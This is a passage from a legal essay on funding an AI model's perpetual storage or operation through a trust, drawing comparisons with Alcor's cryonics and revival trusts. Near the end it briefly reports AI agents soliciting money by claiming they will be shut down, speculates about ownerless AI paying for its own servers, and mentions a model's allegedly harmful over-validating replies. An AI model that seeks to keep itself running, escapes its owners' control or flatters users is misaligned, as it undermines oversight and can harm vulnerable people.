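Alcor says it designed the trusts to pay for storage from investment income alone, but the 1997 agreement lets the trustees spend capital too. The working target is to spend no more than 2% of the fund each year.

The 2011 paper shows how Alcor uses that target to set a price. Each storage vessel holds either 45 heads or four whole bodies and five heads, and each new vessel added at least $10,000 a year in costs, not counting labour. Alcor estimated one whole body's share at about $2,200 a year. Dividing that by 2% gives $110,000, the amount Alcor then set aside for each whole-body patient.

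In 2011, storing 107 patients cost Alcor about $170,000, or nearly $1,600 each. Liquid nitrogen cost $50,000, labour cost another $50,000, and most of the rest went on the building and equipment. If the cost per patient has since risen only with inflation, Alcor now spends roughly $550,000 a year, about 1.8% of the Care Trust.

The fund was once less secure. By 2010 Alcor was drawing 5% a year from it, because too many patients had arrived with too little money. Late that year an unexpected bequest doubled the fund, and the draw fell to about 2.5%. Without the bequest, the fund might have failed by now. The 2011 paper acknowledges that this was luck, and that an organisation "cannot plan on unplanned revenue".

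The present rules are stricter about extras. Under the operating agreement of Alcor (2017), as amended in 2023, the Care Trust may set money aside for research only after a year in which the fund returned at least 5%. Storage must also have cost less than 2% of the fund in that year and in each of the two years before it. The woman could use a similar test to decide when her trustee may buy a faster machine or pay for extra conversations.

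At a 2% withdrawal rate, the small model's fund had a 57% chance of eventually running out, assuming it typically grew 2% a year after inflation. If an untaxed fund with plenty of shares typically grows 4% instead, the same method gives a chance of about 5%. The woman's trust will pay tax, so she shouldn't copy Alcor's percentage. The 1990 article that proposed the 2% target added a safety margin and recommended capital of 100 times the yearly cost, which her $2 million also provides.

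A well-funded trust still needs somebody to do the work. A newsletter from early 2026, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*, calls the Patient Care Trust "very healthy" but says that Alcor's operations have struggled to keep pace. If Alcor closed, the trustees would have to ask a court to make the older trust independent or find another organisation to take the patients. The woman's trustee could replace a bankrupt hosting company much more easily.

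### Keeping money for the person who comes back

A revival trust raises harder legal problems than a storage fund because its intended recipient is dead and may never be revived. Alcor's *Asset Preservation Trust* provides members with a model document for this purpose. Alcor recommends it for people with at least $500,000, and there is a pooled version for those with $25,000 or more. The model trust cannot pay for the preservation itself, so a drafting mistake should not interrupt anyone's preservation.

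Levenberg (2011), in *Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead*, looks for a way to give a frozen person rights under existing law. People can already leave money to grandchildren not yet conceived, and a court can appoint someone to protect those grandchildren's interests. Levenberg argues that a frozen person is likewise someone who may exist later. But an unconceived child cannot be a trust's only beneficiary, so under this theory a revival trust also needs a living beneficiary.

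Lawyers meet that need with an interim beneficiary, who may receive money until the revival. Biostasis' *Bootstrap Personhood*, a 2013 column, says the usual choice is the cryonics organisation. The organisation is less likely than relatives to try to end the trust early and take the property.

Lawyers who write these trusts disagree about whether a revived client would be the same person. Peggy Hoyt, a Florida estate planner whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, thinks so, and often names relatives or the cryonics facility as interim beneficiaries. Mark House, an Arizona lawyer who works with Alcor and has advised about 100 cryonics clients, thinks the revived person would legally be someone new, and he makes that person the only beneficiary. House's design is riskier on Levenberg's reasoning, unless the trust can also rely on a purpose-trust statute.

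Hoyt also makes each client define revival. Some insist on being the same person with their memory intact, while others would accept a clone or a brain uploaded to a computer. House leaves the decision to a trust protector, who can also amend the document. Since no protector will live for centuries, House has been working with Alcor on committees that take over when the original protector dies and appoint new members after a set number of years.

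The woman could use the same kind of committee to choose her enforcers. It would have an easier question to answer than House's committees, because it could compare a new version of her model with recorded output from the original, and nobody has a comparable record of a person.

A trust document should also say what happens if scientists conclude that revival is impossible. Victoria Haneman, a law professor at Creighton University, expects that a court would then review the trust, and recommends naming a charity or someone else to receive the money. It is still unclear who would decide whether revival is impossible. A trustee who earns a yearly fee has a financial reason to keep the trust going, and a charity that is next in line might want to end it too early.

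### Revival from a "mind file"

Some revival trusts are much more like trusts for maintaining software. Greenleaf Trust describes clients who hope to be revived from a mind file, a large collection of data about a person that future software might turn into a conscious copy. The Terasem Movement Foundation lets people build one for free from photographs, videos and documents, and more than 56,000 had signed up when Greenleaf wrote.

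Storing a mind file is the same technical task as storing the woman's memory files, but the legal aim is very different because the revived mind is supposed to receive the money. The Biostasis column warns that an uploaded mind might not be a legal person and so could not own anything. Utah bars governmental entities from recognising AI as a legal person, so a court there might have to refuse the money to a mind that ran as software, even if everyone agreed that it had the dead person's memories.

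The woman's trust avoids this problem because her model never has to own anything. A mind file, unlike a frozen body, can be copied, so two companies could each run a copy and both copies could claim the fund. Anyone who counts running a mind file as revival should specify which copy inherits, or that the copies share the fund.

### "A Trust for Ted's Head"

When the baseball player Ted Williams died in 2002, his children fought over his remains. One said he had wanted cremation. The others produced a short handwritten note, signed by Williams, asking for preservation, and they won. Alcor has stored him ever since, despite later allegations that staff mistreated his head. Mohammed searched a legal database and found no state or federal statute regulating the cryonics industry.

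*A Trust for Ted's Head* (Simmons, 2019), which Gerry Beyer reviewed for Jotwell, proposes using a purpose trust to enforce a cryonics contract. The contract may need enforcing long after the customer's death, and it isn't obvious who could sue if the company let the body thaw. Relatives may not care, and the estate will have closed. The trust would sign the contract, own the preserved body or head, and have the money to inspect the company and take it to court. Its trustee would also decide when medicine was ready to attempt a revival, and would support the person if the revival succeeded.

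Simmons says the governing law must have abolished both the rule against perpetuities and the separate limit on how long purpose trusts can last. It must also allow a trust without a beneficiary and let the trust own the thing it looks after. He chooses South Dakota and the Cayman Islands, which meet all four conditions and also tax trusts lightly.

The woman's trust needs these same conditions, so the article supports choosing South Dakota for a model too. The last condition probably explains why Delaware, whose statute doesn't address it, isn't on the list.

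The choice of law in a cryonics trust may fail because of where the remains are stored. Simmons warns that the state where the body lies is likely to determine which trust rules apply, and Alcor stores its patients in Arizona. This is easier to avoid with software, because the woman can keep her money and at least one full copy of the model in South Dakota, even if the machine her friends use is somewhere else.

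Simmons also suggests returning any leftover money to the dead person's estate if revival fails. This satisfies the rule against perpetuities in states that still have it, because the estate's right vests immediately. The woman should not copy this part, because her nephew would then profit if the model failed.

### How far a model resembles a body

A model is easier to own than a preserved head. According to Beyer's review, the law has never settled whether a corpse is property, so a trustee's title to a head might turn out to have little legal force. But a trustee can own a drive outright and hold a licence to use the model stored on it.

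A model is also far easier to protect than a frozen body, which cannot be copied and is ruined by a single thaw. A trustee can keep the weights in three places and restore a damaged copy from a good one. The early cryonics failures are good evidence that relatives stop paying, but a missed payment would do less harm to a stored model, because a drive in a cupboard may survive a few years of neglect that would destroy a frozen patient.

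The comparison with Alcor makes the woman's plan look easier to fund than it is. Alcor's patients only need to be stored, and more than 200 of them share the same staff and building. Her trust would spend $8,500 a year to store one model and $20,000 to run it. Alcor's record suggests that a fund can pay for passive storage for decades, but it offers little evidence about whether a fund can pay for a machine that must keep working and that engineers must replace every few years.

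A revival trust has an intended recipient and a natural end, because the frozen person might one day be revived and demand the accounts, though the prospect is remote. The woman's server trust has no such future recipient. However, it is much easier to show that her purpose is possible, because the trustee can demonstrate a working language model in court, whereas a court could decide that revival will never happen.

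The custodians also differ. Beyer counted only four companies that preserve people, so a trustee who distrusts one has few alternatives. Thousands of companies can host a computer, and the woman's trustee can move the model within days. But an ordinary host lacks the personal stake that Alcor's trustees have, because they expect to be preserved in its tanks themselves.

Owners of AI models could borrow that feature by forming a joint fund and choosing its trustees from among themselves. If 100 people each contributed $200,000 to store their models, the fund would hold $20 million and could spend $200,000 a year at a rate of 1%. Drives, space and electricity for all the models would cost about $30,000 at the earlier prices, leaving $170,000 for an engineer, a trustee company, an enforcer and any tax. That is probably enough for storage and an occasional test, but not for 100 machines that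 run all day. Such a fund would suit the man with $200,000 much better than a trust of his own, but it would expose every member to the same bad investment or dishonest treasurer.

### Whether a court has upheld one

No court is known to have upheld or struck down a revival trust. In 2011, Levenberg expected challengers to argue that children are born all the time, whereas nobody has ever been revived from cryonic storage. In 2024, Bloomberg Government still described these trusts as resting on "a tower of assumptions". Lawyers draft them and clients pay for them, but that is weak evidence that a court would uphold one.

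Alcor's storage trusts have a longer record, and the IRS approved the Care Trust's tax exemption in 2017. That approval helps a charity that stores research specimens, but it doesn't settle how a judge should treat a private trust for software. Greenleaf Trust expects challenges to revival trusts to come from disinherited heirs, or from an attorney general who thinks a perpetual trust with no beneficiary is against public policy.

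## How the trust can be challenged, changed or ended

The woman's nephew is the heir most likely to sue, because he gets the $2 million if the trust fails. He can argue, as relatives do in ordinary will contests, that she did not understand what she was signing or that someone put undue pressure on her.

The second argument, undue influence, is unusual here because she talked every day for ten years to the model her money now supports. Undue influence normally means pressure from a person, and the model cannot own anything. The nephew could more plausibly accuse a company that sold her the software or expects to host it. Her lawyer should read the logs before the nephew's lawyer does, to check whether the model ever brought up her will.

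Under section 3546 of the Delaware Code, a person has 120 days to dispute that a trust was validly created once the trustee notifies them of it in writing. Nobody can start such a case more than two years after the death of the settlor, the person who created the trust. The trustee can give notice while the settlor is alive, which forces a challenger to sue while the settlor can testify and can still change their will. Northern Trust describes the *Burd* case of 2025, the first under this procedure in which the allegedly incompetent person testified. A disinherited child alleged undue influence and elder abuse, and lost.

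The deadline is especially valuable to a perpetual trust because it stops a relative from arguing in 2150 that the trust was void from the start. But if the trust exists only in her will, relatives can attack it by contesting the will under separate rules. She should therefore create the trust and put some money in it during her lifetime. If the trustee then neglected the model, she could sue it herself under section 3303 of the Delaware Code.

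She can also add a no-contest clause, which takes away the gift of anyone who sues and loses. The clause deters only someone who has a gift to lose. If the nephew is due $1 million and could win another $2 million, suing makes financial sense only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than one in three, ignoring legal costs. If he is due $50,000 and could win the same $2 million, a 3% chance is enough.

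Neither device stops claims by people who accept that the trust is valid. Most American states let a surviving spouse reject the will and take a fixed share of the estate, often a third or a half, though the spouse can usually waive this right in a signed agreement. Many European countries reserve a share for children. Creditors are paid before any gift in a will, and they can undo a lifetime gift that left the giver unable to pay her debts.

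### Purposes that judges find useless

Simmons considers the rules against capriciousness the greatest obstacle to a settlor with unusual wishes. Courts have used them to reject purposes that seemed wasteful or pointless. In *Brown v Burdett* (1882), an English judge would not enforce directions to board up a house. In *M'Caig v University of Glasgow* (1907), a Scottish court rejected memorials to a family as "a sheer waste of money". The case closest to a trust for maintaining a server is *Kelly v Nichols* (1891), in which a Rhode Island court struck down a trust to keep a clock in repair.

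The clock trust would probably have failed anyway for lack of a beneficiary, so it is hard to tell how much the judges' opinion of its purpose mattered. Other courts have been more tolerant. In 1883, a South Carolina court allowed owners to set the terms of a gift "no matter how whimsical or capricious they may be", as long as the terms were lawful.

The woman also has a better argument than the owner of the boarded-up house, because running one copy of a public model doesn't stop anyone else from using it, while boarding up the house stopped anyone from living there. The nephew would have to object to the expense, but a small model costs little in electricity.

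Delaware's section 3303 declares a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of disposition", and South Dakota directs judges to favour validity. Neither state's purpose-trust statute mentions capriciousness, so a judge could still consider it as a matter of public policy. Simmons observes that trusts for identifiable people never seem to be examined for capriciousness. The friends who may talk to the model therefore protect the trust from such a challenge, and the risk grows when the last of them dies. In Delaware, the deadline for challenging the trust's creation will usually have passed by then.

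### When the fund is too large

When judges suspect that a pet trust is capricious, they usually reduce its funding and leave its purpose unchanged. Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner, left a trust for her dog, Trouble. Newspapers reported the sum as $12 million, but Simmons puts it at $6 million. The probate court cut it to $2 million after hearing evidence of the dog's life expectancy and yearly expenses, which included $100,000 for security and $8,000 for grooming. Even without interest, $2 million would have covered those two expenses for more than 18 years.

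South Dakota's section 55-1-21.2, which AnimalLaw.info reprints, gives courts a similar power over every purpose trust. A judge may reduce a fund that "substantially exceeds the amount required for the intended purposes", but should consider letting the trust run for a reasonable time first.

A judge can use a dog's life expectancy to work out how many years of care a trust must pay for. A perpetual trust has no end date, so the amount it needs depends on how much of the fund the trustee can safely spend each year. Suppose computing and engineering become almost free, and the woman's yearly costs fall from $20,000 to $12,000. At a spending rate of 2% she needs $600,000, and the nephew's expert will say her $2 million fund is more than three times what she needs. The trustee's expert will answer that a fund spending 2% a year may well run out. At 1% she needs $1.2 million, and the excess looks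 much less substantial.

The section does not specify which rate the judge must use, so the trust document should state that the purpose requires a reserve of, say, 100 years' costs.

The trust document should also name who gets any excess. Under the 2018 Act of the South Dakota Legislature, money that a court removes from the trust goes to whoever the document names to receive leftover property. If it names no one and the trust came from a specific gift in a will, the money goes to whoever inherits the rest of the estate, here the nephew. He would then stand to gain up to $1.4 million by asking a court to remove the excess. She could instead name a software archive with no connection to her family.

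A trustee might also argue that the court may reduce only "the property transferred to the trustee", meaning what the settlor put in, and not later growth. Growth has also caused disputes over charitable trusts. The Buck Trust, for the needy of Marin County in California, grew from $9 million to more than $300 million, which led to a petition to spend the money more widely. A court refused the petition in 1986.

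Delaware's purpose-trust section gives courts no express power to cut a fund, which is another reason for the woman with $36.2 million left after estate tax to choose Delaware. Her model costs $220,000 a year. Even if the trust spends only 1% of its fund each year, $22 million would cover that, so a South Dakota judge could decide that the other $14 million is more than the trust needs.

### When the purpose fails

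Courts have long had a power called cy pres to redirect a charitable trust to the nearest workable purpose. In 1617, for example, Francis Bacon heard that a gift to Emmanuel College, Cambridge, was too small to support six scholars and two fellows, so he moved the fellows' money to the scholars. Courts traditionally confined the power to charities, so a private purpose trust would fail if its purpose became impossible.

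South Dakota's section 55-1-21.3 has permitted cy pres for purpose trusts since 2018, although it does not use the term. Northern Trust is therefore mistaken when it writes that Delaware's purpose-trust statute is the only one to permit it. Simmons also cites a scholar who reports that Jersey applies cy pres to these trusts.

The two American versions differ a good deal. If the purposes are or become "impossible, inexpedient, or unlawful", a South Dakota court must order the trustee to carry out the settlor's general purposes "as nearly as can be". "Inexpedient" is vague enough that a judge might apply it to a model with no users.

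Delaware's section 3541 is much narrower, allowing the court to step in only if the purpose becomes unlawful under the state or federal constitution, or if the trust would no longer serve any purpose. The court must then use the property consistently with the settlor's purposes and may not return it to her heirs, unless the trust document provides otherwise. This version better suits a settlor who distrusts future judges.

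Suppose that by 2090 no machine on sale can run the woman's model. Moving it to new hardware changes only how the trust carries out its purpose, and the sample clause already allows that without a court. If every attempt fails, a judge has to decide what comes closest to the original purpose. One option is to store the weights until somebody finds a way to run them. Another is to give a modern model her memory files and have it imitate the old one, which her friends might prefer. The clause rules out the second option by stating that no other model would replace hers.

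Suppose a regulator bans running the model because it is dangerous, but the trustee may still store it. The Delaware court probably cannot change the purpose, because an ordinary safety law does not make the purpose unconstitutional and storage is still a purpose. A South Dakota court would have to act, and would presumably order storage alone.

An order to delete every copy is harder, because nothing close to the original purpose remains lawful. The trustee could perhaps keep her memory files and records of old conversations. When looking for the nearest lawful purpose, judges have sometimes chosen one far from the original. In *Da Costa v De Pas* (1754), a testator had left money for teaching the Jewish faith, which was then illegal, and the court used it to instruct Christian foundlings. The woman should list her fallback purposes in order and end with one that no regulator is likely to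 ban.

Courts can also change how a trust pursues its purpose without changing the purpose itself, which lawyers call deviation. Joseph Pulitzer's will forbade his trustees to sell shares in the company that published his *World* newspapers. In 1931, with the company losing money, a New York court let them sell, because he had mainly wanted to provide for his beneficiaries. Delaware's section 3306 preserves this kind of power over how trustees keep, manage and sell property. A court could use it to let trustees buy other hardware if the settlor had unwisely insisted on one brand of chip.

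### Changes without a court

While the woman is alive, the Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025) lets her change even the trust's purpose, if every serving fiduciary agrees or does not object in writing. If she loses capacity, a guardian of her property may be able to sign for her with the supervising court's approval, and the nephew is a natural candidate for that role. The document can exclude this procedure, and should at least exclude it when someone else would sign for her.

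That route is unavailable after her death. The Delaware Code's *Nonjudicial settlement agreements* (2025) still lets "interested persons" settle most questions among themselves. They may agree on what the document means, what the trustee earns and whether the trustee is liable for past conduct, but they may not violate a material purpose of the trust or change its purpose where a court could not. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, each serving enforcer of a trust without beneficiaries is an interested person.

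The trustee and the enforcer could agree that "reasonable cost" in the sample clause means no more than $500 a year. The original model would then be too expensive to run, although nobody had formally altered the purpose. They could also agree to release the trustee from liability for leaving the machine off for five years. The woman's friends might be able to object, since the statute also covers people who have an interest under the document's express terms. The woman should define "reasonable cost" herself and require court approval for any agreement that releases the trustee.

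A vacancy in the office of enforcer is more dangerous, because the rule that makes enforcers interested persons applies only "if one or more enforcers are serving", and the same act removes the need for any beneficiary's agreement. If the only enforcer has died, the trustee may need hardly anyone's signature but its own. The trust document should forbid all such agreements until a new enforcer takes office.

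Delaware trustees can also change a trust's administrative terms through a merger. Morris Nichols explains that since July 2026 a trustee may create an empty trust with the terms it prefers, merge it into the existing trust and run the existing trust under the new terms. The merger may not materially change certain terms about who receives the property, but a trustee could still claim that the quarterly tests are merely administrative. The woman should require the enforcer's written consent to any merger, and to decanting, in which a trustee moves the property into a trust with different terms.

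South Dakota gives trustees less freedom to change or end the trust. The South Dakota Legislature's *Modification or termination of trust* depends on the written consent of all the beneficiaries, and a pure purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the trustee would normally have to go to court. The South Dakota Legislature's *Petition to modify terms of trust* allows the court to change or even end the trust if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, doing so would substantially further the settlor's purposes.

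A hybrid trust has beneficiaries, so the friends might all agree to end it and share the money. They will probably fail if the trust must continue to achieve a material purpose, so the trust document should state that keeping the model is a material purpose.

### Ending a small trust

The man with $200,000 faces a simpler threat if his trust's value falls below $150,000. *Termination of noncharitable trusts valued under one hundred fifty thousand dollars*, section 55-3-27 of South Dakota's code, lets a trustee end such a trust without a court's permission unless its terms provide otherwise.

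Section 55-3-27 almost certainly applies to a software trust. Although the section is in a chapter on trusts for third-party beneficiaries, the South Dakota Legislature's *Application of chapter* extends that chapter to "all trusts". The only purpose trusts that section 55-3-27 exempts are those that care for animals, and this exemption would be unnecessary if the section did not cover purpose trusts.

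If the settlor's fund pays $8,500 a year for storage and earns 2% above inflation of 2.5%, it will drop below $150,000 in about twenty years. A trustee who no longer wants to manage such a small account could then close it and distribute the money according to the settlor's "probable intention", even though the fund could have paid for storage for roughly another twelve years.

He can prevent this with one sentence in the document. He might add that if the fees become too high for the fund, the trustee must first ask the court to appoint a cheaper one, as the same section allows.

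Delaware sets no dollar threshold, but section 3542 lets a trustee end a trust whose running costs would defeat or substantially impair its purpose. The trustee must first notify the people entitled to the trust's money, and must pay the property to one or more beneficiaries. The section is poorly suited to a pure purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries to pay, but it is still worth excluding by name in the trust document.

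### When another court refuses the chosen law

American courts usually respect a settlor's choice of law, unless it offends a strong public policy of the state most closely connected with the dispute. A North Carolina judge, for example, would look at the state General Assembly's *Trust purposes*, which requires a trust to have purposes that are lawful, possible and consistent with public policy, and to be "for the benefit of its beneficiaries". The wording comes from the Uniform Trust Code, which allows purpose trusts but limits their enforcement to 21 years. The judge could therefore accept the settlor's purpose and still object to the trust lasting forever.

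The trustee's location may then matter more than the strength of the argument. In *Hanson v Denckla* (1958), a Florida court had declared a Delaware trust invalid. The US Supreme Court held that the Florida court had no power over the Delaware trustee, which had no office and did no business in Florida, so Delaware could disregard the ruling. A trust company with a branch in the settlor's home state may not have the same defence.

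South Dakota has tried to prepare for such conflicts. Its legislature's *Fiduciaries and Trusts* lists separate sections on orders from other states and foreign countries, and one on replacing a trustee after a foreign court acts. But no state statute can override the constitutional duty to honour another state's valid final judgment, so the main protection is still to keep the trustee and the money out of the other court's reach.

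Foreign courts add further uncertainty. England applies the Hague Trusts Convention of 1985, which covers property held "for a specified purpose", so it can cover a Delaware trust that has no beneficiary. An English judge may still refuse to apply terms that are manifestly incompatible with public policy. Germany has not joined the convention, so a court there might treat the trustee as the outright owner of a server in Berlin. The trustee's own creditors could then try to seize the server.

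### When the model can no longer be used

A trust can lose its model even if every legal challenge to the trust fails. If it pays for access to a hosted model and the developer withdraws that model, the trustee has nothing to buy but can go on charging for its time. Ending the trust at once might be premature, because the developer could release the weights later. It would be sensible for the trust document to provide for a lower trustee's fee during the wait, and for the money to go elsewhere if the model is still unavailable after perhaps ten years.

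The end of a licence is more abrupt, since the trustee may have to delete its copies. Before deleting them, the trustee should ask the developer for permission to keep one copy without running it. The need for permission may eventually end, because a company's copyright in the United States lasts no more than 120 years from creation. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

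If the trust company goes bankrupt, its creditors generally cannot take property that it holds in trust. The handover to a new trustee is riskier because, under Delaware's section 3544, the new trustee normally has no duty to examine its predecessor's accounts unless it has reason to suspect a breach, and it is liable only for the property it receives. If it receives two good copies and a dead drive, it normally need not find out why the drive failed, so the enforcer should check every copy before the old trustee leaves.

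The skills to maintain old code will disappear more gradually. Each yearly restoration drill may take longer than the last, and fewer engineers may bid for the work. The trustee should pay for a rewrite while somebody can still compare the new code's output with the old code's.

### Threats, early signs and safeguards

| Threat | Early sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An heir contests the trust | Questions about the settlor's capacity | Create the trust in her lifetime, notify the heir, and leave a gift worth keeping |
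| A spouse or creditor claims a share | A marriage, or large debts | A signed waiver; proof at funding that she can pay her debts |
| A judge finds the purpose useless | The last user dies | Name users and explain why the model matters |
| A court cuts the fund | Spending falls far below 1% of the fund | State the reserve required; give any excess to an unconnected archive |
| The purpose becomes impossible or unlawful | A failed drill, a new bill or a regulator's letter | List fallbacks in order |
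| The trustee and enforcer weaken the terms | A proposed "interpretation", or a vacant office | Define key terms; allow no agreements or mergers without an enforcer |
| The trustee ends a small trust | The fund nears $150,000 | Exclude the power expressly |
| Another court rejects the chosen law | A lawsuit in the settlor's home state | Keep the trustee, money and one full copy in the chosen state |
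| The developer withdraws the model or licence | A retirement notice or a claim of breach | Obtain weights early; ask to store a copy without running it |
| The trustee fails | Late reports, or a sale of the company | Name successors and check every copy at the handover |
| Nobody can maintain the code | Drills take longer; fewer engineers bid | Pay for a rewrite while the old version still runs |

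## Whether the law should allow it

Every safeguard that protects a trust from heirs, judges or regulators also makes it harder for living people to undo the settlor's instructions after her death. South Dakota and Delaware accept this. Whether they should may depend on whether the trust maintains a stored file or a machine that runs all day.

### Her own money

While she is alive, the woman may spend $2 million on running her model or on a yacht, and her nephew cannot stop her. She may also give the money away when she dies. Letting her leave it for the model's upkeep forever seems a small extension of these rights.

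But a living owner suffers the consequences of her mistakes and can change her mind. Dukeminier and Krier explain the old perpetuities period similarly. English judges let a father tie up land for relatives he knew, because he could judge which of them were incompetent, but he could know nothing about the unborn. By that reasoning, the woman's wishes deserve respect for roughly as long as the friends she named are alive.

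Her one advantage over the father is that she knows exactly what her model will be like in 2150, because the trustee must keep the same file. But she can't know what else $20,000 a year could buy by then, whether anyone will want to talk to the model, or whether people will think it dangerous. Those unknowns matter little if the trust only stores the weights, but a good deal if it keeps the model running.

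### Attachment to a companion or a work

*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) describes people who wear engagement rings for their AI companions and mourn when an update changes those companions. Many users were angry when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026. The law already allows people to set up trusts for dogs and graves they are attached to, so lawmakers need a reason to refuse a trust for an AI companion that someone has talked to for ten years.

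A trust to keep a model running is harder to justify than a trust to feed a dog, partly because a model, as far as anyone knows, doesn't suffer when it is switched off the way a dog does when it goes hungry. Users' attachment to a model justifies a trust only while some of those users are alive.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests how attachment might last longer. It imagines a family that talks for decades to an AI trained on a late matriarch's diaries and messages, until her great-grandchildren regard it as an ancestor they have a duty to look after. The paper compares this to the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has been a legal person since 2017 and is an ancestor to the local Māori. A family that felt this way could presumably pay the electricity bill itself, but the early cryonics families who stopped paying show the risk of relying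 on that.

Someone who trained a model as a work of art may feel much as the woman does. Strangers may also come to value the work, which is a further reason to allow the trust.

### Research

The case for keeping many old models is strong, but it mainly supports charities, which can already last for ever. Old models are evidence of what people built in the 2020s, storing one is cheap, and nobody can train exactly the same one again once the last copy is gone. Scholars would not benefit, however, from a private trust that admits only the woman's friends.

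Her defenders could answer that archives keep what seems important at the time, and that attics have saved a good deal that archives turned away. That is true, but someone eventually has to be allowed to see what was saved. A legislature could require a perpetual software trust to admit researchers 30 years after the settlor's death, with the friends' conversations removed.

### If the model itself matters

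The argument from the model's own interests assumes that the model may have interests, that continuing to exist is one of them, and that a trust would serve that interest. Cheong leaves the first assumption open but lists what the law would have to consider if a companion were sentient, including its continued existence, freedom from suffering and protection from forced modification.

These interests can conflict. If the model turned out to find running unpleasant, ordering the trustee to run it for centuries would be cruel, and the sample clause would stop the trustee from running an altered version while the original still worked. Storage is safer because it leaves people free to restart the model once they know more. If everyone became confident that the model was someone rather than something, a trust would be the wrong device, because the trustee owns the model as property and the model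 would need something closer to a guardian.

### The dead hand

Dukeminier and Krier group the problems of perpetual trusts under inalienability, "first-generation monopoly" and duration. The woman's trust mostly avoids inalienability, because her trustee may sell the investments and even the model. It has no beneficiaries, so it also avoids one of the problems of duration, which is that beneficiaries multiply over time. The first-generation monopoly is harder to excuse, because one person decides in 2026 what a fund will be for and everyone born later has to live with the decision.

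The legal historian Lawrence Friedman doubts that anybody really achieves perpetuity. In Hirsch's account of Friedman's essay for Jotwell, grave-care funds have trouble keeping up with costs, and the lettering on the stones fades anyway. Charitable foundations last longer, but courts change their terms until little but the founder's name is left.

Hirsch adds that the same thing has happened to family trusts. As states let them last longer, courts gained more power to modify them, because living people would not put up with centuries of outdated restrictions. The woman wants her trust to last that long without being modified, and Delaware mostly allows this because its power to redirect a purpose trust is narrow. That makes her trust harder to defend than a perpetual family trust, whose terms a court can update.

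### Money, electricity and oversight

Electricity use is a weaker objection than it sounds. The small model uses less than half as much electricity as an average American home, and the large one uses about as much as eight homes. A million small models would use roughly 0.1% of US electricity.

A million such trusts would also hold $2 trillion. That money would be invested in other people's businesses, so the living would give up only the engineers, chips and officials' time that the trusts pay for each year. But a rich fund can grow larger than its purpose requires. If the $36.2 million left for the large model earns a steady 2% after tax and inflation and spends $220,000 a year, the fund for that one model will hold about $194 million in a century and $1.3 billion in two, in today's money.

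In *Anti Trusts*, Kades objects to private trusts in general. Other legal entities have clear owners, clear purposes or both, whereas a private trust can serve any purpose on any conditions, and lawyers use that freedom to defeat creditors and avoid estate tax. Kades would replace most private trusts with a narrower form, the Restricted Donative Trust.

The woman's trust doesn't involve those abuses. It pays income tax at the highest rates and doesn't protect an extravagant heir from creditors. But it depends on the same flexibility as the trusts Kades dislikes, so it would probably disappear along with them.

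The objection with the most evidence is that oversight is weak. An inactive enforcer can leave a trust unsupervised, and the statutes also let settlors lower the standard the trustee must meet. According to FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, Delaware and South Dakota allow a trust's terms to restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties, and Delaware lets them excuse a trustee for anything short of "willful misconduct". Such a term might well protect a trustee who forgot to switch the computer on for five years.

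A good lawyer can draft a trust that avoids all these problems, which answers the woman's worry. The legislature's worry remains, because the statute also governs trusts whose settlors used a downloaded form instead of a lawyer.

### Crawford's reforms on two funds

Crawford argues that trust law's shift towards the settlor's wishes displaces people with rights, concentrates discretion in trustees and raises questions about who gets what. Crawford proposes giving purpose trusts a new legal category and name, heavier fiduciary duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on resources. These changes would affect the man's $200,000 storage fund and the $36.2 million server fund very differently.

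Giving these funds a legal name other than "trust" would not disadvantage the people who set them up, and might help them realize that nobody will have a beneficiary's right to complain. It would also let a legislature write rules for the funds without disturbing family trusts. The risk is that the new category could lose a trust's protection from the trustee's creditors or go unrecognized under the Hague Trusts Convention, which would matter especially for a fund with servers in several countries.

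**Heavier duties** could mean banning terms that excuse a careless trustee. Trustees would charge for the extra liability. If the man's trustee raised its fee from $5,000 to $7,000, his money would last about 24 years instead of 32, but the extra charge would hardly affect the large fund.

**More oversight** looks like the best value of the five. Suppose a state office required a yearly one-page report and followed up with anyone who failed to send it. A $500 filing fee would shorten the man's trust by a little over two years, but someone other than the enforcer would notice if the reports stopped. The large fund could afford a full audit and an inspector with access to the machine.

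A time limit of ninety years would never affect the man, whose money would run out long before then. It would stop the large fund, but it is hard to say why ninety is the right number. Dukeminier and Krier complain that the uniform act that introduced a ninety-year period replaced a principle with a number, and that such numbers invite extension. A better rule might require the trustee to show a court every thirty years that somebody still uses the model. If nobody does, the trustee should stop running the model but keep storing it. Any limit should end the funding without requiring the trustee to delete the file.

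**A cap** could limit each fund to 100 years' costs. The man's limit would be $850,000, more than four times what he has. The limit for the large model would be $22 million, so about $14 million would go elsewhere. The state would have to repeat the test, because a fund that began at $22 million would grow to about $91 million in a century on the same assumptions. A flat cap of $1 million would be simpler, but it would prohibit the large model and leave the small one with a dangerously thin reserve.

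There seems to be a good case for letting a small storage fund run for ever, provided it reports yearly. A large fund that keeps a private model running also needs the time limit and the cap.

### A running model with no living owner

Cheong reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o while facing eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly validating replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. If a trust had owned a copy, its trustee would have had a duty to keep it replying to users.

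Leibo and colleagues describe a worse case, an AI that finds its own funding, pays for its servers and outlives its owner. If it harms somebody, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) likewise treats an agent with no principal as more worrying than one whose principal is hidden. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI agents are already making crude attempts to raise money, sending a flood of messages that ask for $20 and say they will be shut down without it.

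The woman's model would have an owner, because the trust company owns the machine, the files and the money. The model can't spend any of the money. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that if an AI is property, whoever uses it as a tool is responsible for the liabilities that result. A regulator could order the company to stop, and no term in a trust can require a trustee to break the law. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts might "arrest" an ownerless AI as they arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach, but with a trust, claimants can sue the trustee.

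A developer might withdraw a model as unsafe even though no law forbids running it. The trustee would still have a duty to keep it running, and the enforcer could sue the trustee for shutting it down as a precaution. Neglect is also dangerous, since a company that has stopped paying attention may leave a machine on and connected to the internet. The trust's copy adds little risk if anyone can download the model, but it could add more if it is the last copy of a private one.

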